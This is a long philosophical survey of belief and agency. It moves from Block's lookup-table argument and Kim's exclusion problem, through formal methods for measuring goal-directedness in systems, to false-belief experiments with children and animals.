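If behavior is all that matters, systems that behave alike should have the same beliefs. Stich recounts an example in which Dennett accepted this. A robot, Ruth, has inner processes that model those of a person, Mary. Another robot, Sally, gives the same outputs as Ruth for the same inputs, but computes them differently. Sally's delays and slips may not match Mary's, but Dennett thought that ascribing Mary's beliefs to Sally would predict Sally's actions just as well. He also had reason to ignore the program because people probably don't share one. If having a belief meant being in a certain state of a certain program, psychologists might discover that no two people believe the same thing.

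*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a far more extreme case than Sally. Block's machine takes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. The programmers have stored one sensible reply to every remark the judge might open with, perhaps what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They have stored another reply to everything the judge might say next, and so on for an hour. The machine looks up the conversation so far and types the reply stored for it. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

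Block objected to how this machine produces its answers. He allowed that other machines might be intelligent, so he was not making Searle's point that no program has original intentionality. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own ability. Block added that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, because its processing would be just as simple.

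The table would be enormous even for a short conversation. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. The machine needs only one reply each time, so the size of the table depends on how many different remarks the judge could make. One remark requires 10^15 stored replies, two require 10^30, and six require 10^90. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so the table for six remarks would not fit even if each atom could store a whole reply.

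These numbers are too low, because a judge may also type nonsense, and the machine must have an answer. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limited the judge to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, and still counted about 10^367 possible inputs per turn. Over 50 exchanges, that comes to about 10^18,350 branches. (McDermott gives 10^17,500, which makes no difference to his argument.)

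Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a memorizing machine could keep talking. He assumed 200 words a minute and five bits of information per word, or about 17 bits a second, so each extra second of talk multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000. He then assumed storage of one bit in every Planck volume, a region vastly smaller than an atom. At that density, a store the size of the universe would cover about 37 seconds of conversation. When he allowed for the time signals take to cross the store, the limit fell to about 27 seconds. With a trillion bits per cubic centimeter, a store one mile in radius would last less than six seconds.

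Block replied to such objections that his machine only has to be logically possible. A definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly is a claim about what intelligence is, so one conceivable exception refutes it. He also argued that the obstacle is physical, not psychological. If matter were infinitely divisible, the table might fit inside a head without any change in how human minds work.

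Both sides are right about different claims. Shieber's calculation shows that a real system that talks sensibly for several minutes is not just looking up its replies. He had argued earlier that for this reason the Turing test can reveal whether a system meets the extra conditions on intelligence that the test's critics propose. But Block's machine is still a problem for Dennett, because for the hour it can converse, it meets his standard for a believer. Anyone who knows Aunt Bertha can predict its replies from her beliefs and desires. The compression test does not exclude the machine either, because a program that modeled her would describe the table far more briefly than a list of every entry.

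### Adding a condition on the inside

Dennett saw the difficulty in 1978, when he responded to an early version of Block's paper. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the resources required. Block pointed out that this makes intelligence depend partly on inner processing, which was his own thesis. He also found the condition ambiguous. If it requires only that the explosion stay within the available resources, a large enough table could satisfy it. If it rules out any explosion, people might fail it, since human thinking may also only postpone one.

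Block suspected that such conditions would keep facing new counterexamples. He imagined a computer that predicts what someone would type by calculating the path of every particle in their body. The computer solves the same equations repeatedly, perhaps without a combinatorial explosion. Block doubted that it thinks, but admitted that he had not fully argued for this. The doubt is weaker than the one about the table, because the simulation has inner states that change as the person's do.

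The condition Block did defend excludes very little. He imagined Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and enjoy their films, but whose minds work on very different principles. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His lookup table shows that some ways of producing behavior are too simple to count as thinking, but it gives no reason to require the same processing in every thinker, let alone sentences in a language of thought. Dennett can accept Block's condition and still deny that each belief matches a separate structure.

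McDermott disputes even this. Suppose programmers had a working computer model of a person and used automatic rules to transform it into a faster program, until only a table remained. He argues that if the model had mental states, its optimized version should too. But optimization guarantees only the same answers. A printed multiplication table gives the same products as a child who multiplies, and nobody thinks the paper does arithmetic. McDermott is more convincing about cases halfway between a table and an ordinary program. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks for the name. A pure table needs a separate branch for every name, while a program that stores the name needs only one. Block thought that tricks like this might shrink the table without making the machine any smarter. McDermott replies that nobody has come close to shrinking it enough without solving the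 hard problems of language and knowledge, and that a machine that had solved them would no longer be obviously stupid.

### Whether beliefs do any causal work

People usually assume that Anna walked to the bakery because she believed that the bus would stop there. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument challenges this assumption even if the belief is real. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit and does so. A pattern of firing in its neurons was physically sufficient to produce the movement. The intention supervenes on that pattern, which means that the intention could not have been different without some physical difference. Kim then applied his exclusion principle: if one property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it can cause the same effect. By this principle, if the intention is distinct from the firing pattern, it did not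 cause the movement.

Many philosophers deny that an intention is identical to any one neural pattern, because different patterns can realize it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Kim thought these philosophers must either give up the claim that types of mental state make a causal difference or identify those types with physical types.

Dennett approached causation through experiments. A restaurant puts a sign reading "Free Lunch" in its window. In New York it draws a crowd, but in Tokyo it draws fewer people because fewer passersby can read it. Changing the sign's color or typeface affects the crowd much less than changing what it means to passersby. Dennett held that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power, since altering one thing reliably alters the other. This is good evidence that meaning matters,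 but it doesn't answer Kim, who can point out that every change in what people believe about lunch is also a change in their brains.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, meet Kim on this point by distinguishing what is sufficient for an effect from what makes the difference to it. On their account, C makes a difference to E if both of these conditions hold:

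- In every relevantly similar situation where C is present, E is present.
- In every relevantly similar situation where C is absent, E is absent.

Their simplest example comes from Stephen Yablo. A pigeon that pecks at all red things and nothing else sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but it did not make the difference, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target. The target's being red was sufficient and also made the difference.

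The monkey example comes from research by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded individual neurons in a region that encodes plans to reach. Their program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. The program relied on average firing rates, and many different firing sequences give the same average. Suppose that if the neurons had fired in a slightly different sequence with the same average, the monkey would still have intended to reach for the fruit and done so. Then the intention meets both conditions, but the exact sequence fails the second.

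List and Menzies call such a causal relation realization-insensitive, because the effect does not depend on how the neurons realize the intention. In these cases the intention is a cause and the exact firing pattern is not, so the intention excludes the pattern as a cause, the reverse of what Kim described. If the reach depended on the exact pattern and the intention still met both conditions, both would be causes, and the exclusion principle would be false. Kim's result follows only if the intention fails a condition that the pattern meets, for instance because the monkey could easily have had the same intention in a form that produced no reach. Experiments are needed to determine which of these cases holds.

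Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that Kim's problem depends on a biased conception of causation, but thinks List and Menzies rely too heavily on whether a relation is sensitive to its realization. A defender of Kim could insist that a cause must produce its effect, and that only the neurons do that. But "the exact firing sequence" would be a poor answer to someone who wants to know how to stop the monkey from reaching, since most other sequences with the same average would have had the same result.

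The account still needs a way to identify a belief or intention apart from the behavior it explains. If "Anna believes that the bus stops at the bakery" meant only that she goes there and says so, it could not explain why she does. The neural recordings provide this for the monkey, and researchers now look for comparable signals inside language models. The recordings revealed an average over many cells, not a sentence, which suits Dennett's idea of a measurement better than Fodor's syntactoscope. However, an intention to reach for one of eight targets is much simpler than a belief about a bus stop, and Fodor's argument from systematic thought concerns the more complicated beliefs.

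## Formal methods for deciding whether behavior is that of an agent

The program that read the monkey's neurons only had to predict which target the monkey would reach for, because its designers assumed that the monkey had goals. Since 2018, several research groups have looked for a calculation that would determine whether a system has goals at all. All of them drew on Dennett, but their methods require different information about a system and can give opposite answers for the same system.

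### Device or agent?

Suppose an object on a grid moves straight right for ten steps and stops. It may be a device that follows one of four simple rules (always move right, left, up or down) or an agent heading for one of 100 possible places. Suppose also that one rule and one goal each give this path a probability of 1, and all the others give it a probability of 0. If the four rules were equally likely beforehand, and so were the 100 goals, the path has a probability of 1/4 if the object is a device and 1/100 if it is an agent. The path therefore favors the device explanation by 25 to 1.

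Now suppose that walls block the straight line, and the only shortest route to the same place takes 14 steps: ten right, two up and two down. If the object takes this route, the path's probability under the agent explanation is still 1/100. "Always move right" is wrong on four steps. Even a looser rule that allows for random errors on four steps in 14 gives the route a probability of only about three in a million. The path now favors an agent by about 14,000 to 1. A longer list of devices could reverse the result again, for example if it included a rule for getting around walls.

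Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this comparison with a much longer list. They describe a device by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by what it optimizes. (They left out the design stance.) The calculation takes a record of inputs and outputs and averages its probability over all the devices, which gives M_d, and over all the agents, which gives M_g. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives

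P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tested the method on a triangle moving through a maze that contained balloons in four colors. A device's next move could depend on its last move and on what was directly in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. An agent's goal was one of the four balloons. Both kinds of description allowed for errors. In the table, each score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a description assigned to the path, so lower scores are better.

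| Path | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | over 100 billion to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To a balloon by a poor route | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Changing from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | about 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
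| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for a device |

Dividing a score by 0.693 converts it to bits, so this method also compares description lengths. It can favor an agent as the explanation even when the behavior is quite inefficient. The poor route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, but the balloon was so hard to reach that an agent remained the better explanation.

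The last two rows show how much the result depends on which explanations are compared. The agent score of 30.30 allows the agent to change its goal. An agent limited to one goal scores 92.14 on the same path, which would favor a device by about a trillion to 1. The method rated the random path 92 percent likely to be a device, but giving each direction a 25 percent chance at every step would have scored 138.6, better than either explanation. The final probability does not show whether both explanations are poor. The tests also do not show that the method can detect real agents, because the experimenters could make the triangle follow any path they liked.

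In a more general version, Orseau and colleagues considered every device that a computer program can describe, and treated shorter programs as more likely. But a device program can reproduce any agent by containing a general-purpose planner and running it, so the agent description can be shorter by at most the length of the planner. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd accounts of the lemonade seller were only a few lines longer than the sensible one. Penalizing programs for their running time reduces this problem. But if the penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning, everything may look like an agent, so Orseau and colleagues suggested lowering the prior probability of complex goals to compensate. Someone has to choose the size of that correction, and a different choice could change whether something is classified as an agent.

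### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, asked whether a machine's internal states can consistently stand for beliefs, rather than comparing predictions. They assumed that the observer already knows how the machine's internal state changes with each input, which they admit is a lot to assume.

The observer starts by inventing a decision problem for the machine. It has hidden states, actions that affect them, sensor readings that give partial information about them, and rewards. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The observer then assigns a belief to each state m of the machine. The belief is a set of probabilities ψ(h | m), one for each hidden state h. Let ω(m) be the machine's output in state m, and let κ(h′, i | h, a) be the probability, in the invented problem,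 that action a in hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and sensor reading i. If input i takes the machine from m to m′, the interpretation is consistent when

ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ_h κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m) / Σ_h Σ_k κ(k, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m)

and

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

The first equation requires the machine's new state to stand for the belief you get by applying Bayes' rule to the old belief and the input. In the second, π* is the best policy for the invented problem, so the machine must always output the best action for its current belief.

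Their example is a machine based on a decision problem that Edward Sondik had solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which the interpretation treats as the probability that the hidden state is 1 and not 2. At 0.5, the machine outputs action 2. In the invented problem, this leaves a 45 percent chance that the hidden state is 1. Sensor reading 1 then has a probability of 90 percent in hidden state 1 and 40 percent in hidden state 2. If that reading arrives, Bayes' rule gives

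0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The machine's update formula isn't written in terms of probabilities, but it also moves the state from 0.5 to 0.648. If the machine starts at 0.5 and receives reading 2 twice, its state falls to 0.12 and then to about 0.105. The second value is below a threshold of 0.1188, so the output changes to action 1. The second equation is satisfied only if changing actions at that threshold is also the best policy.

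A consistent interpretation may still be wrong, because the test doesn't examine the machine's real surroundings. The hidden states may exist only in the interpretation, and even a machine without outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it acts. But the test is very strict about errors. A machine that rounded 0.648 to 0.65 would fail under this interpretation, and people would presumably fail too, since they update their beliefs much less exactly.

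Block's lookup machine, however, could pass. Each of its states corresponds to the whole conversation up to that point, so an interpreter can assign to the state whatever belief that conversation would justify. The machine's replies must also be the best ones for some goal, but an interpreter who may choose any goal can always find one for which they are.

### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved a general result of this kind in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. Their observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, but nothing about its internal states. The observer imagines an environment and an event that counts as success, and may attribute this environment and goal to the system if no other behavior would be more likely to achieve success at least once.

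Every system has some permissible attribution. For example, if success is equally likely whatever the system does, all behavior is equally good. A stronger theorem covers deterministic systems, which always respond the same way to the same history. For each of them, there is an environment in which its behavior is the only optimal behavior, because any departure from it would make success impossible. Dennett's lectern can therefore be a perfectly rational agent, and so can the lemonade seller who wants to do exactly what he does.

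These attributions also remain consistent over time. If behavior π is optimal for environment ε, then after one action and one input, the remaining behavior π′ is optimal for an updated environment ε′. The update follows Bayes' rule but also assumes that the system has not succeeded yet. Suppose that the first step succeeds 90 percent of the time and leads to room X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it leads to room Y, where only action B brings success. A system that can't tell the rooms apart should choose B, because its choice matters only in room Y, where it has not yet succeeded. An observer might infer from this choice that the system believes it is in room Y, although room X is nine times as likely.

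McGregor and colleagues say their theorem challenges methods like that of Orseau and colleagues. In a more technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they write that their work calls into question whether such methods can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

The theorem rules out any test based only on whether some goal fits the behavior. But Orseau and colleagues also consider how probable the goal was beforehand. A goal that specifies every move takes about as long to describe as the behavior itself, so their approach gives it almost no prior probability, and it has no advantage over a list of the moves. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent this way would ever be useful, and they acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank attributions. They suspect that limits on memory and computation may eventually provide a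 ranking. Until then, an observer who wants to separate agents from everything else must supply a preference for some goals over others, as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer did.

### Changing what the actions do

Another approach is to experiment on the system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to classifying a system as an agent or a device by which description compresses its behavior better. First, if a system only ever makes one choice between left and right, its behavior is too short for a goal to compress. Second, a record of what a system did doesn't show what it would have done in other circumstances. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might therefore count as an agent that wants to stop the water.

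Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. This definition is close to Bennett's view that an animal has food as a goal if, in a new situation, it would do whatever gets it food.

In the main example in "Discovering Agents", a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slides in the wrong direction. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. An experimenter can reverse these figures by putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, or by making the mouse slide the wrong way three times in four. In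 either case, a mouse that wants the cheese should switch to going left once it has had enough trials to learn about the change.

The experimenter can also test whether the mouse cares about where it ends up or only about the cheese, by making the chance of getting cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

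Kenton and colleagues turned these tests into algorithms. The procedure changes one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, records which decision rules respond, and repeats the changes after cutting causal links. It outputs a diagram that labels the decisions and the goals they serve. Kenton and colleagues proved that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. The test therefore relies on rationality too, so a mouse that never works out what has happened to the ice will look less like an agent.

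The result also depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the system. A thermostat does not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which no longer adapt once training has ended. They think this helps explain how simple agents get their goals. But by the same reasoning, a rock that a plumber chose to block a pipe is also part of an agent, so including whoever made or chose an object reveals little about the object itself.

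### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score. The observer chooses a candidate goal, written as a utility function U, and uses the noisily rational formula to predict the system's decisions, adjusting the reliability β until the predictions fit as well as possible. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement over guessing. When the agent can see the current state of its environment, it is

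MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_β(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, π_β is the noisily rational policy, Pa_D is the information available at decision D, and n_D is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system does.

Suppose that a mouse can tell whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting β also predicts 80 percent. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. A score of 0.19 is about 0.28 bits, so someone betting on the mouse at even money could double their wealth 0.28 times per bet, by the same formula that gave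 Jones 0.085 doublings per dot.

Doubling the value of the cheese leaves the score unchanged, because only the product of β and the value affects the predictions. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases.

They tested the measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As they made its moves more random, the score fell toward zero. When they enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four, the score for the true goal also fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying. They then used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the agent's moves. The score for that goal stayed high because the agent went to the nearest target squares, so the search found a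 narrower goal than the one the agent was built to pursue.

The measure can also fail to distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, it scores at least as high for the goal of controlling tomorrow's state as for that of controlling next week's. Cutting the causal link between the two states, as Kenton and colleagues do, could distinguish the two goals.

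### What each method assumes

The rock in the pipe shows how far the methods can disagree.

| Method | What the observer needs | What the observer chooses | The rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of inputs and outputs | Prior probabilities for devices and goals | May count as an agent |
| Biehl and Virgo | The machine's internal workings | A decision problem and a belief for each state | An agent, in a suitable invented problem |
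| McGregor and colleagues | Responses to all possible inputs | Any environment and goal | An agent for some goal |
| Kenton and colleagues | Experiments that change what actions do | The variables and the system's boundary | Not an agent |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The policy, and a way to try others in the same environment | Candidate goals and variables | Highest possible score |

The last entry follows from the formula. Suppose the rock could have had any of eight sizes, only one of which would block the pipe. If the observer treats the rock's size as a decision, the score is log 8, or 2.08, the maximum for eight options. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from goals that merely happen to fit, but they leave this for future work. Intervening seems the right way to exclude the rock, though many systems are hard to experiment on.

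Most of the later criticism concerns the choices in the third column. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a maze without any cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so they argue that wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for it. They concede in a footnote that the mouse's score would be zero, but reply that zero is also the highest score possible in that maze. This objection is not a serious problem if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intended, because a mouse's behavior in a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether it wants cheese.

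Their other objections are harder to answer. A mouse that always eats the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its score won't show which unless the maze offers it a choice. The narrow goal in the cliff experiment is an example of this problem. With a second mouse, each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

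Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues similarly that agency in general depends on four commitments, including where the system's boundary lies and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. The thermostat example supports this, since the thermostat is an agent only if the boundary includes its designers. But once an observer has fixed the boundary, the variables and the candidate goals, how well a goal predicts the behavior is a fact about the system, just as usable information is a fact once the observer's prediction rules are fixed.

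Another correction separates effort from ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a language model's moves on a grid became less accurate as the grid grew and obstacles multiplied. MacDermott and colleagues' measure cannot show whether such an agent is trying less or finding the task harder. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. The score is 1 for an agent that fully uses them, even if it performs badly, and 0 for random behavior. The observer must measure the relevant abilities separately, which is possible only for tasks where someone can identify those abilities.

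Beliefs have received less attention than goals. Of the five methods, only Biehl and Virgo's assigns beliefs to particular internal states, and it applies only to machines that update their beliefs without error. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still treats defining beliefs and goals precisely as an open problem.

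## How infants and animals read goals and beliefs

By the age of five, most children can predict without any of these formulas what someone with a false belief will do. Psychologists usually test this ability with a short story about a hidden object, a method that grew out of a debate about a chimpanzee.

### Why the test uses a false belief

In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, their term for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah films of a person facing a difficulty, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and stopped each film before the person solved the problem. Sarah then chose between photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a chair. She chose the solution in 21 of the first 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff concluded that she had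 understood what the person wanted.

The philosophers Dennett, Bennett and Gilbert Harman found the same gap in this reasoning. Sarah might have picked the photograph that showed how she would get the bananas herself, without considering the person's mind. When people's beliefs are true, an observer can often predict their actions from the situation alone. Harman proposed a test in which one chimpanzee watches a second chimpanzee see a banana go into one of two pots. While the second is distracted, someone moves the banana to the other pot. If the first expects the second to reach into the original pot, it must be using more than its own knowledge of where the banana is.

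Dennett pointed out that young children enjoy watching a character act on a false belief at Punch and Judy shows. They squeal when Punch is about to throw a box over a cliff, because they saw Judy escape from it and know he thinks she is still inside. Dennett also required any test of whether a subject understands beliefs to be new to that subject, as Tauzin (2025) recalls in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, because an animal that has practiced a task may be repeating whatever earned it a reward.

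Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a test for children in 1983. In the test's story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The children point to where they think Maxi will look for it. None of the children between three and four chose the blue cupboard consistently, compared with 57 percent of those between four and six and 86 percent of those between six and nine.

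Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used a shorter version of the false-belief task, with two dolls, in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Of 27 typically developing children, with an average age of about four and a half, 23 said that Sally would look in the basket. So did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome, but only four of 20 autistic children, whose average age was almost 12. All the children could say where the marble was and where it had started, so the autistic children's wrong answers were not due to forgetting.

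Many psychologists later attributed autistic people's social difficulties to a missing theory of mind. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt this. Some autistic children have passed the test in every study, and autistic adults often do as well as other adults. Failing is also hard to interpret, because a child has to follow the story, understand the question and resist pointing to where the marble really is. Passing is better evidence, although a child who guesses between two places will be right half the time.

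### The teleological stance

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants begin with a simpler strategy, the teleological stance. An observer who takes this stance expects an action to achieve its goal as efficiently as the physical constraints allow. This expectation plays the same role as the assumption of rationality in the intentional stance. It also lets the observer infer the action, the goal or the constraints from the other two. (The teleological design stance of Vermaas and colleagues is a separate idea, a way of assigning functions to objects.)

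In 1995 Gergely, Csibra and two colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animated film in which a small circle jumped over a barrier and touched a large circle on the other side. They repeated the film until the infants lost interest, then showed them two new films without the barrier. In one, the small circle made the same jump. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump. A control group that had first watched the circle jump with the barrier off to one side, where it blocked nothing, showed no such difference.

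The infants apparently expected the circle to adapt once the barrier was gone, as Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. Csibra and colleagues reported in 2003 that twelve-month-olds could also infer a hidden constraint. After watching a circle jump over an area hidden by a screen, they looked longer if the screen was removed and there was no obstacle behind it, but nine-month-olds did not.

An infant who looks longer at one film than at another can tell them apart and finds something in one of them more interesting. In the 1995 experiment, novelty can't explain why the infants looked longer at the jump, because they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new. A general liking for jumps can't explain it either, because the control group would have shared it. The best explanation is that the jump surprised the infants once it no longer served a purpose. But they may have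 attributed a goal to the circle, or only expected moving things to take the shortest open route. Looking times can't easily distinguish these possibilities, and a group average doesn't show that every infant had the same expectation.

Interpretation is harder still when one scene contains more than the other. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* describes looking-time studies of whether infants assume that a single person acts coherently. In one study, infants saw outcomes with either one person or two. Infants might prefer to look at two people whatever happened before, so the researchers had to compare those who had seen actions with contrary goals to a baseline group. Seeing one person or two affected looking times differently in the two groups, but the evidence was modest (p = .044).

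Despite the title of Gergely and Csibra's 1995 paper, "Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age", the infants could have formed their expectation without attributing any beliefs. An observer taking the teleological stance explains an action only by the barrier that is there, while one taking the intentional stance explains it by the barrier the agent believes is there. If the circle wrongly believed the barrier was still in place, jumping would be sensible, but an observer using only the teleological stance would find it wasteful. Such an observer would also expect Anna to walk straight to her new bus stop on the morning the council moved it, whereas her neighbor, who knew that nobody had told her, expected her at the bakery.

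### Whether infants track false beliefs

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds seem to predict a person's actions from her beliefs, even when those beliefs are false. The infants watched a woman put a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. If the toy moved to a yellow box while she could not see it, they looked longer when she reached into the yellow box than when she reached into the green one. If she had watched the toy move, they looked longer when she reached into the green one. In both cases, they seemed surprised when she did not act on what she believed.

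Other methods gave similar results. Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported in 2007 that two-year-olds watching a film looked ahead to where a person with a false belief was about to reach. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2023), 15-month-olds watched characters open boxes for someone who wanted a particular toy. When the characters had not seen the toy move, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the toy's original box, even though that attempt to help failed.

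If infants attribute beliefs, they should attribute them to particular people. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, repeated the looking-time test but replaced the person halfway through. The infants carried their expectations over to the new person, who had no reason to share the first one's belief. This makes it less likely that the infants were tracking what each person believed.

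The original findings have also been hard to reproduce. Zimmer cites a review of 65 published and unpublished studies in which failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes. A large attempt to repeat Southgate's experiment failed in two laboratories, even though some of the original researchers took part. In several studies, including *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* by Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), participants did not reliably look ahead even in the practice films, where nobody had a false belief. Researchers can't use this measure to test for predictions about beliefs if it fails to detect simpler predictions about goals.

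In *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018) concluded that the question was still open and called for a large joint study. Supporters and critics of the early findings worked together on one, called ManyBabies 2. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) reported its first results in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*. This first stage examined whether toddlers and adults distinguish an agent who knows where something is from one who doesn't, leaving false beliefs for later. The analysis covered 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months, tested in 37 laboratories, and 703 adults.

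In the films, a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. In the knowledge version, the bear sees the mouse move. In the ignorance version, the bear leaves before the mouse comes out of the tunnel and returns only when the mouse is in the second box. In both versions, the bear then enters the tunnel, and for four seconds an eye tracker records which exit the viewer watches. Viewers who keep track of what the bear knows should look more at the exit nearest the mouse in the knowledge version than in the ignorance version.

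The adults did. They spent about 58 percent of their looking time on the mouse's side in the knowledge version and 38 percent in the ignorance version, based on the statistical model fitted to the first test film. These figures count only looks at the two exits. The toddlers showed the opposite pattern, spending 56 percent of their time on the mouse's side in the knowledge version and 66 percent in the ignorance version. The difference was fairly clear in their looking times but much less clear in where they looked first.

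The teleological stance would explain part of the toddlers' result if they were taking it. The bear wants the mouse, so the efficient route leads to the mouse, whatever the bear has seen. But this doesn't explain why the toddlers looked at the mouse's side more when the bear was ignorant. They may also have been watching for the mouse instead of predicting where the bear would go. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, 18-month-olds waiting for a hidden object to reappear looked more toward its real location, and did so equally whether another person's belief about the location was true or false.

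Schuwerk and colleagues suggest that the films may have demanded too much attention. While the mouse changed boxes, adults looked back and forth between the two animals more often when the bear was watching. The toddlers kept their eyes mostly on the mouse, so they may not have noticed what the bear could see. The result is therefore weak evidence that toddlers can't track knowledge, but it does undermine confidence in smaller experiments that use the same kind of measure. After a decade of ManyBabies projects, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that larger samples alone can't overcome the methods' limitations.

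### Orders of intentionality

In a 1983 paper, Dennett discussed how biologists could use the intentional stance to study animal behavior in the wild. He classified intentional systems by order. A first-order system has beliefs and desires, but none about beliefs and desires. A second-order system also has beliefs or desires about mental states, its own or someone else's. Each higher order adds beliefs or desires about those of the order below.

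Dennett's main example was the vervet monkey, which gives different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Suppose one vervet, Tom, gives the leopard call and another, Sam, runs up a tree. He set out several explanations of Tom's call.

| Order | Why Tom calls |
|---|---|
| Zero | Seeing a leopard makes him call, as a pinprick makes a person yelp |
| First | He wants Sam to run into the trees |
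| Second | He wants Sam to believe that there is a leopard |
| Third | He wants Sam to believe that Tom wants him to run into the trees |
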